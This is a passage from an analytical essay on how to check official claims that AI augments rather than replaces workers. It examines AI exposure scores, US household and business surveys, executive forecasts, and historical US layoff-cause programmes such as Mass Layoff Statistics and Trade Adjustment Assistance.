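Berg, who worked on both editions, warned on one of her slides that "Exposure ≠ Impact". The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs was less careful when it presented the 2023 index under a headline that began *AI is more likely to improve the quality of jobs*. The text below it described possible changes to job quality, "notably work intensity and autonomy". Such changes are not necessarily improvements, because people may have to work harder or accept closer supervision.

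Jobs and Skills Australia turned a finding about tasks into a forecast about jobs when it publicised its 2025 report on generative AI. The report, *Our Gen AI Transition*, said that the technology "appears to have a greater capacity to augment work than automate work", judging by its current potential at the task level. It expected automation mainly in routine clerical and administrative jobs and stressed that the effect on employment was not predetermined. The agency's press release, *Generative AI to augment and advance the way we work in Australia*, said that AI was likely to augment work "rather than replace jobs through automation".

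In July 2026 Australia's employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, had better evidence to cite, because her department had compared exposure scores with actual employment. According to its media release, *Australia’s labour market remains resilient amid the rise of AI*, employment had grown by 5.6% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 9.5% in the least exposed. If the most exposed occupations had grown as fast as the least exposed, they would have another 3,900 workers for every 100,000 they had in November 2022.

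To Rishworth's credit, the release included this gap and said it might reflect longer-term changes. But she also said the report "reveals" that AI is not causing upheaval, whereas DEWR had written only that it had no evidence of upheaval so far. The 25% rise in software development jobs may be the release's most interesting figure. AI is very good at writing code, so anyone who treated exposure as a forecast of job losses would have been badly wrong about that occupation.

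### What a score leaves out

Jobs and Skills Australia distinguishes exposure to AI from adoption and from adaptation, its term for how workplaces reorganise around AI. A task score covers only exposure. One employer may decide that the software costs too much, or that a person must still sign every letter. Another may buy it and use the savings to hire. The agency's technical papers set out separate measures of exposure to automation and to augmentation, which are more informative than one combined score but still describe only potential.

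Scores also go out of date quickly. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) asked two AI models what percentage of each task AI could do at five stages of development. They then averaged the answers for each of 513 American occupations, weighting tasks by their importance to the job.

| Stage of AI | Average score from ChatGPT | Average score from Claude |
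| --- | --- | --- |
| Before ChatGPT | 25 | 31 |
| Early chatbots | 33 | 42 |
| Models that handle images | 48 | 56 |
| Reasoning models | 64 | 71 |
| Autonomous agents | 81 | 84 |

The agent stage in the last row was a projection in 2025, but Dominski and Lee now date it to the first half of 2026. An official who relies on a score from the chatbot era is describing technology that employers have since replaced.

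The two models' scores also differ in the level of exposure. At the image stage, the average occupation falls on one side of a cut-off of 50 with ChatGPT's scores and on the other with Claude's. The scores match much more closely on which occupations are the most and least exposed, so a ranking is safer to use than a label. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the think tank Equitable Growth, reports that Yin, Vu and Persico similarly found that scores varied substantially with the AI model that produced them. It calls exposure scores in general "conjecture".

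A different method can reverse the main conclusion. The *Global Automation Atlas*, which estimates exposure country by country, finds that exposed tasks lean towards substitution. An auditor who relied on it would start with the opposite expectation from one who relied on the ILO.

### What household surveys show

Researchers have attached occupation scores to the Current Population Survey to find out whether exposed workers are losing jobs. This monthly survey of about 60,000 American households covers occupation, hours and employment, but not AI.

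Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, divided occupations into five equal groups by exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The most exposed workers were not leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations in growing numbers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with four other exposure measures. Two of these, both produced with language models, showed unemployment rising slightly more among exposed workers, by 0.2 and 0.3 points.

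The reassuring gap between the most and least exposed groups has since shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, extended the analysis to 2026 and found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 in the least exposed.

Dominski and Lee used the same survey to compare the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, and at first found a much more negative result. Each extra 10 points of exposure was associated with a fall of about 5.6% in an occupation's employment using ChatGPT's scores, or 8.5% using Claude's, and a rise in unemployment of 0.6 to 0.7 points. These estimates depended on adjustments for workers' characteristics and the kinds of tasks they did. Without the adjustments, the fall in employment was less than 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adjusting is reasonable because exposed workers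 tend to have more education and higher pay, but a result that appears only after adjustment deserves caution.

A later revision compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026 and no longer found a clear fall in total employment. The best estimate was a 1.9% drop for each standard deviation of extra exposure, a typical difference between occupations. The margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 5% to a rise of about 1%, so the data do not rule out a substantial loss.

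For each additional standard deviation of exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, while the numbers in older age groups barely changed. The same comparison showed no such pattern in the years before ChatGPT. The number of young workers fell by about 9% on average in the most exposed quarter of occupations and rose by 3% in the least exposed quarter.

Young people's unemployment did not rise with exposure, which suggests that employers hired fewer of them instead of dismissing more. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a school leaver who would have become a customer service agent but never got the job does not count as an unemployed customer service agent. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's unemployment figures could therefore look reassuring even if entry-level jobs were disappearing.

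The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, tracks employment across the whole economy in a recurring report. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, by researchers who co-wrote the first edition, explains that they measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most exposed occupations should have shrunk. The shares in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs stayed largely steady, and exposure among the unemployed did not rise, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the June 2026 edition again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. A follow-up study that allowed for other differences between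 occupations reached the same conclusion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

That is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but much weaker evidence against smaller losses. Suppose a fifth of all workers have highly exposed jobs, AI eliminates 5% of those jobs, and everyone affected finds other work. Those jobs' share of employment falls only from 20% to 19%. Losses among young workers are even harder to see in total employment. Workers under 30 are about a quarter of the workforce, so an 8% fall in their number lowers total employment by about 2%.

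The three studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Total employment has held up reasonably well, while young people seem to be finding it harder to enter some exposed occupations. Goldschlag points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the household survey is too small to follow narrow groups, such as programmers aged 22 to 25. Payroll records cover many more people, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that they show losses among young workers in exposed jobs.

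None of this proves that AI caused the fall. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, and Goldschlag cites work by Lambert and Schindler suggesting that remote work might explain the pattern. About two fifths of the estimated fall among young workers comes from occupations whose exposure rose less than average, many of which, such as nursing, were doing well. A hiring boom in hospitals makes office jobs look worse by comparison, whether or not AI affects them. Computer and mathematical jobs, where exposure rose most, account for only 2% of the estimate, while customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter.

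### Where a score helps an auditor

An auditor can use occupation scores to decide where to look first. Suppose an auditor wanted to check the Australian Treasurer's expectation that AI would not change the number of federal public servants. Nobody could examine every post in detail, but ranking the work by score would probably put claims processing and routine correspondence near the top. The auditor could then ask those offices for figures on vacancies, paid hours and workloads from before and after the offices adopted AI. The auditor should choose which set of scores to use before seeing the employment figures, because it would otherwise be easy to pick whichever set gave the preferred answer.

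The sample should also include some jobs with low scores. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI does a third of the skilled worker's tasks, and she uses the free time to do a colleague's work, so the firm lets the colleague go. The colleague's job may have been one that AI could hardly do. An auditor who checked only the skilled worker's exposed job would find augmentation and miss the layoff.

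An exposure score cannot show whether anyone kept a promise to augment workers rather than replace them. Officers who do the same tasks with the same software have the same score, even if one benefits office keeps all its posts and another stops filling vacancies.

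## The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses

The US Census Bureau asks employers what effects AI has had, whereas exposure scores estimate what AI could do to a job. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers both tasks and headcount, which makes it the closest thing to an official measurement of the claim that AI augments workers. The results mostly support the claim, but how strongly depends on which firms are in the denominator and on whether a firm with five employees counts as much as one with 50,000.

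### What the survey asks

The survey grew out of one that tracked small businesses during the pandemic, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025). The Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses with employees, from every sector except farming, and splits them into six panels. Each panel gets an online questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year, so new answers arrive every two weeks. Firms can refuse to answer, and the law bars the Bureau from revealing any firm's answers.

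In every edition of the survey, the Census Bureau asks whether the business uses AI. From November 2025 to February 2026, it also asked, in a supplement, what the AI did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the main analysis of the results, reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, around 10% of those asked.

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) asks firms that use AI what they have used it for in the last six months. They can tick more than one answer.

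| Answer on the form | What economists call it |
| --- | --- |
| "Perform a task previously done by an employee" | Substitution |
| "Supplement or enhance a task performed by an employee" | Augmentation |
| "Introduce a new task not previously done by an employee" | Task creation |
| "None of the above" | No effect on tasks |

The Bureau then asks firms that tick the first answer whether AI took over a small, moderate or large number of tasks. It separately asks all AI users "how did the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) affect this business's total employment?" Firms can answer that employment increased, decreased or did not change.

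The form does not define a task, so two managers whose staff correct letters drafted by AI could tick different boxes.

### Two-thirds of which firms?

Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting, that 66% of those firms used it only to augment tasks, and that 2% had reduced employment because of it. Goldschlag, who co-wrote an earlier study of the survey, cites the same paper for what look like different results. He writes that 44% of AI-using firms augment workers, 10% replace tasks and 11% create new ones.

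The 66% and the 44% must be shares of different groups, because firms that only augment cannot outnumber all the firms that augment. The figures are consistent if the 66% leaves out AI users that ticked "None of the above". Bonney and colleagues also say that 91% of firms augment tasks, counting those that also replace or create tasks. If that 91% and Goldschlag's 44% are the same firms, then about 48% of AI users reported any effect on tasks (0.44 ÷ 0.91).

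The table applies these percentages to 1,000 typical American firms. It assumes that the 2% is a share of AI users, since only they answer the employment question.

| Group | Firms out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Use AI | 180 |
| Report any effect on tasks | 87 |
| Augment tasks, with or without other effects | 79 |
| Only augment tasks | 57 |
| Create new tasks | 20 |
| Replace tasks | 18 |
| Report that AI reduced employment | 4 |

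The firms that only augment are therefore about a third of AI users and 6% of all firms. The abstract of the Census Bureau's version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* attributes the 66% to "most users", and the abstract of the version that Bonney and colleagues published with the National Bureau of Economic Research attributes it to "most firms". A minister who repeated either phrase would overstate the evidence, probably in good faith.

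The survey still supports the more careful claim that firms using AI to augment tasks outnumber those using it to replace tasks by more than four to one.

More than half of the firms using AI reported none of the three effects, which is odd given that they chose to use it. In some firms, AI may have taken over tasks from older software, which the survey asks about separately, instead of from people. In others, the person filling in the form may not have known whether AI had any of these effects. The question about tasks has no "do not know" box, unlike the one about using AI.

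### Comparing the two supplements

The Bureau ran its first AI supplement from December 2023 to February 2024, and about 164,500 businesses responded, roughly 16% of those asked. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reported that 26.6% of AI-using firms had used it for tasks previously done by workers; two years later the figure was 10%.

The questions changed between the two supplements, which could explain the apparent steep fall in substitution. The first supplement asked directly whether AI had replaced tasks and covered only AI used to produce goods or services. The second made replacement one box in a list and included firms that used AI only in functions such as marketing. Adding many light users lowers the percentage even if no firm has stopped replacing tasks.

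The share of all firms using AI to replace tasks seems to have grown. About 4% of firms used AI in late 2023, so roughly 11 in every 1,000 were using it to replace tasks, compared with 18 in the second supplement. Among these firms, the share that had replaced more than a small number of tasks rose from 15% to 29%. Some of this growth must come from the broader definition of AI use, but the published figures do not show how much.

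The employment results changed less. In the first supplement, 2.8% of AI users said AI had increased their employment and 2.6% said it had reduced it. Goldschlag reports that in the second, more than 95% again saw no effect, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases.

In early 2024, 6.5% of firms planning to use AI expected it to increase their employment within six months, and 6.1% expected it to reduce their employment. Nobody asked them six months later whether it had, but after two years both increases and decreases were still much rarer than forecast. An auditor should be wary of employers' forecasts about AI, including forecasts of job losses.

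### How wording and weighting change the result

Until November 2025, the survey asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant to exclude simple uses such as drafting emails. The survey now asks whether firms use AI in any business function. According to Goldschlag, the change raised measured adoption from 10% to 17% of firms.

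The effect varied by industry. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) calculated that measured adoption rose by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. One likely reason is that many manufacturers were using AI in the office but not on the production line.

An auditor comparing adoption before and after November 2025 would therefore mistake the effect of a new survey question for a trend in adoption. A commitment that relies on this survey should specify the exact question and what happens if the Bureau rewrites it.

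Allen also compared three surveys from late 2025 that seem to disagree wildly about how common AI is.

| Survey | Who answers | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

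All three could be right. If a company with 10,000 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each do not, then 10% of the firms use AI, but 99% of the workers are at a firm that does. If only 4,000 people at the large company use AI themselves, about 40% of all the workers use it.

Allen thinks the gap probably comes mainly from differences in what the surveys count and in the mix of firms they sample. Weighting seems to explain only part of it. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms in the Census Bureau's data by employment, the adoption rate rose from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between the Bureau's figure and the executives'. Definitions probably explain some of the rest, because the executives' survey also counted technologies such as robotics and autonomous vehicles. Its figure for language models alone was 54%.

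### Two per cent of firms and a quarter of workers

Weighting matters even more for job losses. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, while firms with fewer than 50 make up 95% of firms and employ 27%.

Imagine 1,000 AI-using firms with these proportions and 25,000 workers in total. The nine largest would have about 1,560 workers each, and the 950 smallest about seven each. Suppose 20 firms (2%) say that AI reduced their employment, and each of them lost 5% of its jobs.

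| | All 20 firms are small | 16 are small and 4 are large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms reporting a decrease | 2% | 2% |
| Workers at those firms before the cuts | 140 (0.6%) | 6,360 (25%) |
| Jobs lost | 7 | 318 |

The headline figure is the same in both columns, although the second has about 45 times as many job losses. If another 20 small firms each hired one person because of AI, increases and decreases would be equally common in the survey, but the economy in the second column would still have lost almost 300 jobs.

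The first supplement's results were closer to the left-hand column. Firms that reported decreases were 2.6% of AI users but had 1.2% of the workers at AI-using firms. This pattern may not have lasted, because finance chiefs at large companies said in late 2025 that they expected AI to reduce their headcounts.

Weighting the answers by employment would still not give the number of jobs lost, because a company that cut three jobs ticks the same box as one that cut 3,000.

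In data from the second supplement, Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more business functions were more likely to report job decreases, as were firms that had invested more in adapting their operations to AI. After accounting for both factors, they found no significant link between job decreases and workers' use of AI for tasks such as writing or searching for information.

This correlation has several possible explanations. Firms that are reorganising anyway may both spread AI widely and cut staff. Managers who know their business well may also report more uses of AI and more of its effects. Struggling firms are a less likely explanation, because wider use of AI was also associated with better commercial performance.

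If the pattern holds, the official claim may be true of a chatbot that helps someone write and less true of AI that a company builds into its operations. Governments that promote AI usually want both and rarely distinguish between them in their slogans.

### What the person filling in the form can know

In late 2025, about one respondent in ten did not know whether their business used AI, according to Allen. The effects of AI are harder to know, especially in a large company. In the first supplement, 8% of AI-using firms could not say whether AI had replaced any tasks, but those firms employed 37% of the workers at AI-using firms. The 37% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about seven points, but even the low end of its range is a large share.

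With the same weighting, 97% reported that AI had not changed total employment. The results for that question have no "don't know" category, and the 2025 form does not offer one. A respondent who doesn't know must guess or leave the question blank, and "did not change" is the natural guess. Some of the survey's most reassuring answers may therefore come from people who could not have known. Adding a "don't know" option would show how many respondents are in that position.

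Goldschlag notes that government surveys may reach junior employees who know less about a firm's technology than its leaders do, although researchers disagree about how much this matters. Surveying leaders also has problems. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

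Respondents may also choose "supplement or enhance" because it sounds kinder than saying that a new system does an employee's work. Confidentiality gives them less reason to flatter the firm, but they may still give answers that flatter themselves. The bias could also run the other way. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to present AI as a way to improve efficiency.

Even an honest, well-informed manager may struggle to say what AI caused. Suppose a retailer starts using AI to forecast demand, redesigns its warehouses around the forecasts a year later, and then needs 50 fewer people. The manager could attribute the job losses to the AI or to the redesign. Goldschlag expects such judgements to get harder the longer firms use AI. In April 2026, Ron Jarmin, a long-serving senior official at the Bureau, listed among his findings in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*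 that it is difficult to attribute effects to AI from this survey or others.

The employment question also leaves unclear whether managers should compare headcount with its earlier level or with what it would have been without AI. If a firm planned to hire ten people, bought an AI system and hired nobody, one manager might answer "did not change" and another "decreased". AI may affect jobs mainly by slowing hiring, so the survey could miss much of its effect.

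### What careful sampling can fix

The survey has strengths that most polls about AI lack. The Bureau draws its sample from a register of all private employers outside farming and adjusts the results for differences in response rates between kinds of firms. The sample is also very large. In the first supplement, 2.6% of firms using AI reported job decreases, with a standard error of only 0.13 percentage points.

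The Bureau also tests its questions. Its *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), a draft guide for interviewers, is meant to find out whether people can answer the proposed AI questions as intended and how to fix any that cause trouble. The Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) says that two rounds of these interviews ended in June 2025, before the second supplement went out. The interviews can reveal confusing questions, but they do not check a firm's answers against its payroll.

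Even a large sample can give biased results if the firms that decline to answer differ from those that respond. Suppose 2% of the AI users that responded had cut jobs because of AI, compared with 4% of those that did not. With a response rate of 10%, the true figure would be 3.8%, almost double the published 2%. The Bureau can adjust for a firm's size and industry, which it knows, but not for a reluctance to discuss job cuts. There is no evidence that firms decline for that reason, but the fall in the response rate from 16% to 10% makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

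The survey's great advantage is speed, but mainly for its regular question about AI adoption. By early May 2026, almost 20% of all firms and 37% of those with at least 250 employees were using AI. The Census Bureau asked about tasks and jobs for only one 12-week cycle, so the survey doesn't show how AI has affected them since February 2026.

### A slower survey and a smaller one

The Bureau's Annual Business Survey is more detailed. It covers about 300,000 firms in most years and 850,000 in years when the Bureau also runs its economic census, according to *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025). The longer form lets researchers relate a firm's use of technology to its research spending, its owners and other characteristics.

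The survey is too slow for auditing claims about current AI. The 2023 edition covered 2020 to 2022, and the Bureau released the AI results in autumn 2024. In September 2025 the Census Bureau (2025) publicised the finding that technology, including AI, "did not change overall worker numbers". ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of the survey period, so the finding, which may well be correct, provides almost no evidence about generative AI.

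The annual survey's question about why firms adopt technologies may be its most useful one for an auditor. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023) reports that firms were more likely to cite automating workers' tasks as a reason for adopting AI and robots than for adopting other advanced technologies. Managers usually know why they bought something, even if they cannot tell what it did to employment. Buying a system to automate work does not prove that it replaced workers, but an employer that bought one for that reason would find it awkward to describe it later as pure augmentation.

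Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run a much smaller survey, in which they ask finance chiefs about the size of the effect as well as its direction. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) collected 734 responses from this survey and from other senior finance executives around the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed employment that year and how much it would change it in 2026.

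Half of the finance executives said that AI would not replace any roles, 44% described at least some replacement, and 6% were unsure. In the Census Bureau's survey that same winter, only 10% of businesses using AI reported replacing tasks. The 44% and the 10% are hard to compare because the executives could include replacement they expected in the future, and they worked for larger firms. The median firm in their survey had 118 employees, whereas most American firms have fewer than five.

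Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their headcount by an average of 0.7% in 2026, while smaller ones expected slight growth. Baslandze and colleagues weighted the answers to match the economy and estimated a loss of about 502,000 jobs over the year, or less than 0.4% of employment. More than half of those jobs would be in high-skill services. The researchers expected effects of this size to be hard to detect in national statistics.

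The Census Bureau's tick boxes cannot produce an estimate like this, but the estimate is not very precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs. The executives also chose from ranges, such as a decrease of 1% to 5%, which the researchers generally converted to the midpoint. For a company with 10,000 employees, that answer could mean 100 to 500 lost jobs, and the researchers counted it as 300.

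Finance chiefs' forecasts deserve some trust. Baslandze and colleagues compared earlier answers to the survey with what later happened at the same firms, and found that the executives had predicted sales, prices and wages well. A company's accounts record all three. Its payroll will show whether it employed fewer people at the end of 2026, but the finance chief will still have to estimate how much of any decrease was due to AI.

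## Earlier US programmes that recorded why jobs were lost

The US government spent decades trying to find out why workers lost their jobs, using two methods. In the Mass Layoff Statistics programme, which ended in 2013, state officials telephoned employers after large layoffs and asked for the reason. In Trade Adjustment Assistance, which closed to new cases in 2022, federal investigators examined business records and ruled on whether foreign trade had cost a group of workers their jobs. The telephone calls were cheap, and employers almost never cited automation. The investigations took longer and sometimes went wrong, but investigators could contradict an employer.

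### The automation commission of 1966

In August 1964, after a decade of high unemployment, Congress created a commission on automation to assess how technology had affected jobs and to predict which industries, occupations and places would lose workers over the next ten years. Only two of the fourteen members were economists, according to The New York Review of Books. The others included the union leader Walter Reuther and IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

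*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, distinguished the overall level of unemployment from the displacement of particular workers. The commission argued that unemployment rises when output grows too slowly to keep up with both productivity and the labour force. Output grew by 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. Growth then averaged slightly more than 4.5%, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965 although technology kept advancing. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It helps determine who loses a job, while demand determines how many people are out of work and for how long.

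This was a persuasive answer to anyone who blamed machines for high unemployment in general. It didn't show how many workers machines had displaced, because many displaced workers can find new jobs in a booming economy. Unemployment was down to 3.8% when the members reported in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), yet coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in the seven years after 1947.

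The members also proposed "social accounts" that would weigh the costs of an innovation, including displacement, against its benefits and, where possible, assign those costs to the firms responsible. Local employment offices would forecast jobs one to ten years ahead, and a national body of private citizens would monitor social change. The members worried that if only the government made forecasts, it might suppress some for political reasons. One member, the electricity executive Philip Sporn, thought this remedy was worse than the problem and called a single official monitoring body a denial of "the essence of a free society".

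Charging a firm for displacing workers requires determining which layoffs its machines caused. Federal officials eventually began to collect employers' own explanations for their layoffs.

### Fifty claims in five weeks

During the recession of 1981–82, Congress found that it had no accurate information about mass layoffs and plant closures and ordered the Labor Department to collect some. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Mass Layoff Statistics Program* describes the resulting system, which began with eight states in 1985 and covered every state by 1992.

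The system used records that states already had. Americans who lose their jobs usually claim unemployment insurance from their state, which records the employer. If at least 50 people claimed against the same private employer within five weeks, the state counted a mass layoff. Some states used a lower threshold, such as 35 claims in California, because their weekly data often did not identify the employer. About 30 days later, a state official contacted the employer. If at least 50 people had been out of work for more than 30 days, the official asked how many workers had gone, why, and whether the employer expected to take any of them back.

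The *Employer Interview Script* (2007) had officials explain that answering was voluntary and would take only a few minutes, then ask, "What was the primary reason for the job cutbacks?" The form also had a line for a secondary reason. The Bureau sorted the answers into 25 categories, including "automation/technological advances".

This was an inexpensive way to cover the whole country. At 15 minutes each, the 6,500 interviews needed in 2012 would have taken 1,625 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time employee. Finding the right person to interview and processing the answers must have taken much longer.

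If an employer refused to answer questions about a large layoff, the state still recorded it and used the number of unemployment claims to measure its size. In 2012, 4.6% of employers refused outright, whereas about 90% of the businesses that the Census Bureau asked about AI in its latest supplement did not respond.

### Ten layoffs out of 6,500

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (2013) has the programme's last full year of results.

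| Main reason the employer gave | Layoffs | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak demand, completed contracts and similar | 2,345 | 461,328 |
| End of a season or a vacation period | 2,217 | 402,445 |
| None: refused or did not know | 1,000 | 198,255 |
| Financial trouble or cost cutting | 418 | 85,946 |
| New owner or reorganisation | 313 | 71,128 |
| Automation or technological advances | 10 | 1,613 |
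| Everything else | 197 | 36,497 |
| Total | 6,500 | 1,257,212 |

The two previous years were similar, with nine automation layoffs in 2010 and eight in 2011. Over the three years, employers attributed 3,719 of about 3.6 million job losses to automation, or roughly one in a thousand.

Numbers this small can change sharply from year to year. Women made up 57% of the people who claimed benefits after automation layoffs in 2011 and 38% in 2012, probably because the claimants came from a few different workplaces each year. Missing answers from employers matter even more. If automation caused just 1% of the job losses that employers did not explain in 2012, the true number of automation job losses that year was more than double the published one.

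### Why employers so rarely named automation

Automation may have caused few mass layoffs in those years, when the economy was recovering from a deep recession and many employers had too few customers. But even if automation had been common, the programme would have missed much of it.

The published tables counted each layoff under a single main reason. Commonwealth Bank tied only half of its planned cuts to its voice bot, so an official assigning one main reason would have had to attribute all of the cuts to automation or none of them.

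The categories also overlapped. In 2007 officials added a category for cutting costs and increasing profits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improvements to Mass Layoff Economic Reasons* (2007). Its *Crosswalk Relating Old versus New Reasons for Extended Layoff Events* shows that they also expanded the label "automation" to include technological advances. A company that bought machines to save money and then reorganised around them could honestly choose cost cutting, automation or reorganisation. In 2012 employers attributed 76,105 job losses to cost cutting or reorganisation, 47 times as many as to automation. If one in twenty of those losses was really due to automation, the automation total should have been more than three times as high.

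The Bureau had already worked around this problem for another cause of job loss, the movement of work elsewhere. Until 2004, an employer could give "overseas relocation" as its reason for a layoff. The Bureau then dropped that category and began asking every employer with a non-seasonal layoff whether it had moved work to another place or another company, and how many job losses resulted from the move. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2005* (2006) reports that 277 layoffs, affecting 53,628 workers, involved moving work. In 70% of those layoffs, the employer's stated reason was internal restructuring.

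Looking only at the main reasons would therefore have missed most of the moved work. Even when asked directly, employers could give numbers for only 71% of the moves, so the Bureau published a range of 34,194 to 53,628 workers. The script had no similar direct question about whether a machine or software had taken over the work.

The 50-worker threshold also excluded smaller layoffs, including any at firms with fewer than 50 employees. If Commonwealth Bank had been American and had cut only the 45 roles it tied to the bot, nobody would have called to ask why. The programme once tracked closures of sites with 20 to 49 workers, but stopped after a budget cut in 2004.

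The programme missed gradual reductions, because an employer that automates slowly and does not replace people who retire produces no cluster of unemployment claims. It also did not link layoffs to technology that another company had bought. If a travel agency closed because its customers had started booking online, the programme would probably have recorded the cause as weak demand or bankruptcy.

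### How the programme ended

The programme was never secure. It shut down in November 1992 for lack of money, and officials did not resume collecting data until April 1995. They had changed the definitions by then, so the new figures were not comparable with the old ones. The programme closed again in December 2002, but officials later filled the gap in the data. In 2013, automatic federal spending cuts forced the Bureau to cut more than $30 million, or 5%, from its budget, and it abolished the programme to protect what it considered its core work.

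An auditor who depends on a single government series may lose the data needed to check a claim. If an employer had promised in 2010 to make no large automation layoffs for five years, the series would have ended before the five years were up.

The Bureau also lost the ability to follow the people laid off. The programme had tracked claimants until they stopped claiming or exhausted their benefits, and 15% exhausted them in 2012. It also recorded which business functions the laid-off workers had performed. Such records would be useful now for finding out whether, for example, customer service and sales jobs disappear in the same layoffs.

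Six years after the closure, the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called for better data in *Workforce Automation* (2019). It found that existing federal data did not identify the causes of changes in employment, which made it difficult to tell whether firms' use of AI and robots was responsible.

The Labor Department still surveys people who have lost long-held jobs, but offers them only three broad reasons to choose from. In January 2026, 44% of them (about 1.5 million people) said that their employer had abolished their position or shift, 33% that their workplace had closed or moved, and 23% that there was not enough work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The answers don't show whether AI caused many of these losses or hardly any.

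The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Response Survey on Layoffs and State Workforce Programs* (2023) has already asked a better question. It dropped the 50-worker threshold and asked employers about their most recent layoff since January 2020, however small. "Technological (Automation, etc.)" was one of eight possible reasons, but employers could still choose only one, and "cost cutting" was again among the alternatives.

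### How investigators traced job losses to trade

Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, officials had to determine why jobs were lost because workers' eligibility for aid depended on the cause. Congress created the programme in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs to imports, but made the test very strict. Imports had to be the major cause of the job losses, and a cut in tariffs had to be the major cause of the imports. Officials did not approve any group of workers until 1969.

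The Trade Act of 1974 relaxed the test, requiring only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. The Act defined this as a cause that was "important but not necessarily more important than any other cause". The programme began to help large numbers of people, partly because of the looser test.

A typical case went through these steps:

1. **Petition.** For most of the programme's history, three workers from the same firm could file one. So could a union, the employer or a state employment agency. They had to explain why they suspected trade but did not have to prove it.
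2. **The firm's records.** An investigator at the Labor Department asked the firm for its recent sales, production, employment and imports, and for the names of customers that were buying less.
3. **The customers' records.** The investigator asked those customers how much they had bought from the firm, from other American suppliers and from abroad.
4. **Compulsion.** If a firm or customer did not cooperate, the department could issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence.
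5. **Decision.** The investigator checked whether enough workers had lost their jobs or were about to, whether the firm's sales or production had fallen, whether competing imports had risen, and whether those imports had contributed importantly. Workers could also qualify if their employer had moved production abroad. In later years the department was supposed to decide within 40 days.
6. **Appeal.** Workers who lost could ask the department to reconsider and then go to the US Court of International Trade, which could send the case back for more investigation.

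Customers' answers were often the best evidence. For example, a furniture factory's annual sales might fall from $20 million to $14 million. Its customers might report that they replaced $3 million of those purchases with imports and $1 million with furniture from other American factories, and no longer needed the remaining $2 million. Imports would then explain half of the decline. The Act set no minimum percentage, but an investigator could reasonably conclude that imports had contributed importantly, even if the factory's owner blamed the economy.

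The benefits made certification worth seeking. Certified workers could get free training, help with the cost of moving for a new job, and income support that lasted well beyond normal unemployment insurance. Older workers who took lower-paid jobs could get a temporary wage supplement. The government paid for these benefits, so employers had little to lose from a finding that trade was responsible for the job losses.

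### Solyndra, BMC Software and the luck of the draw

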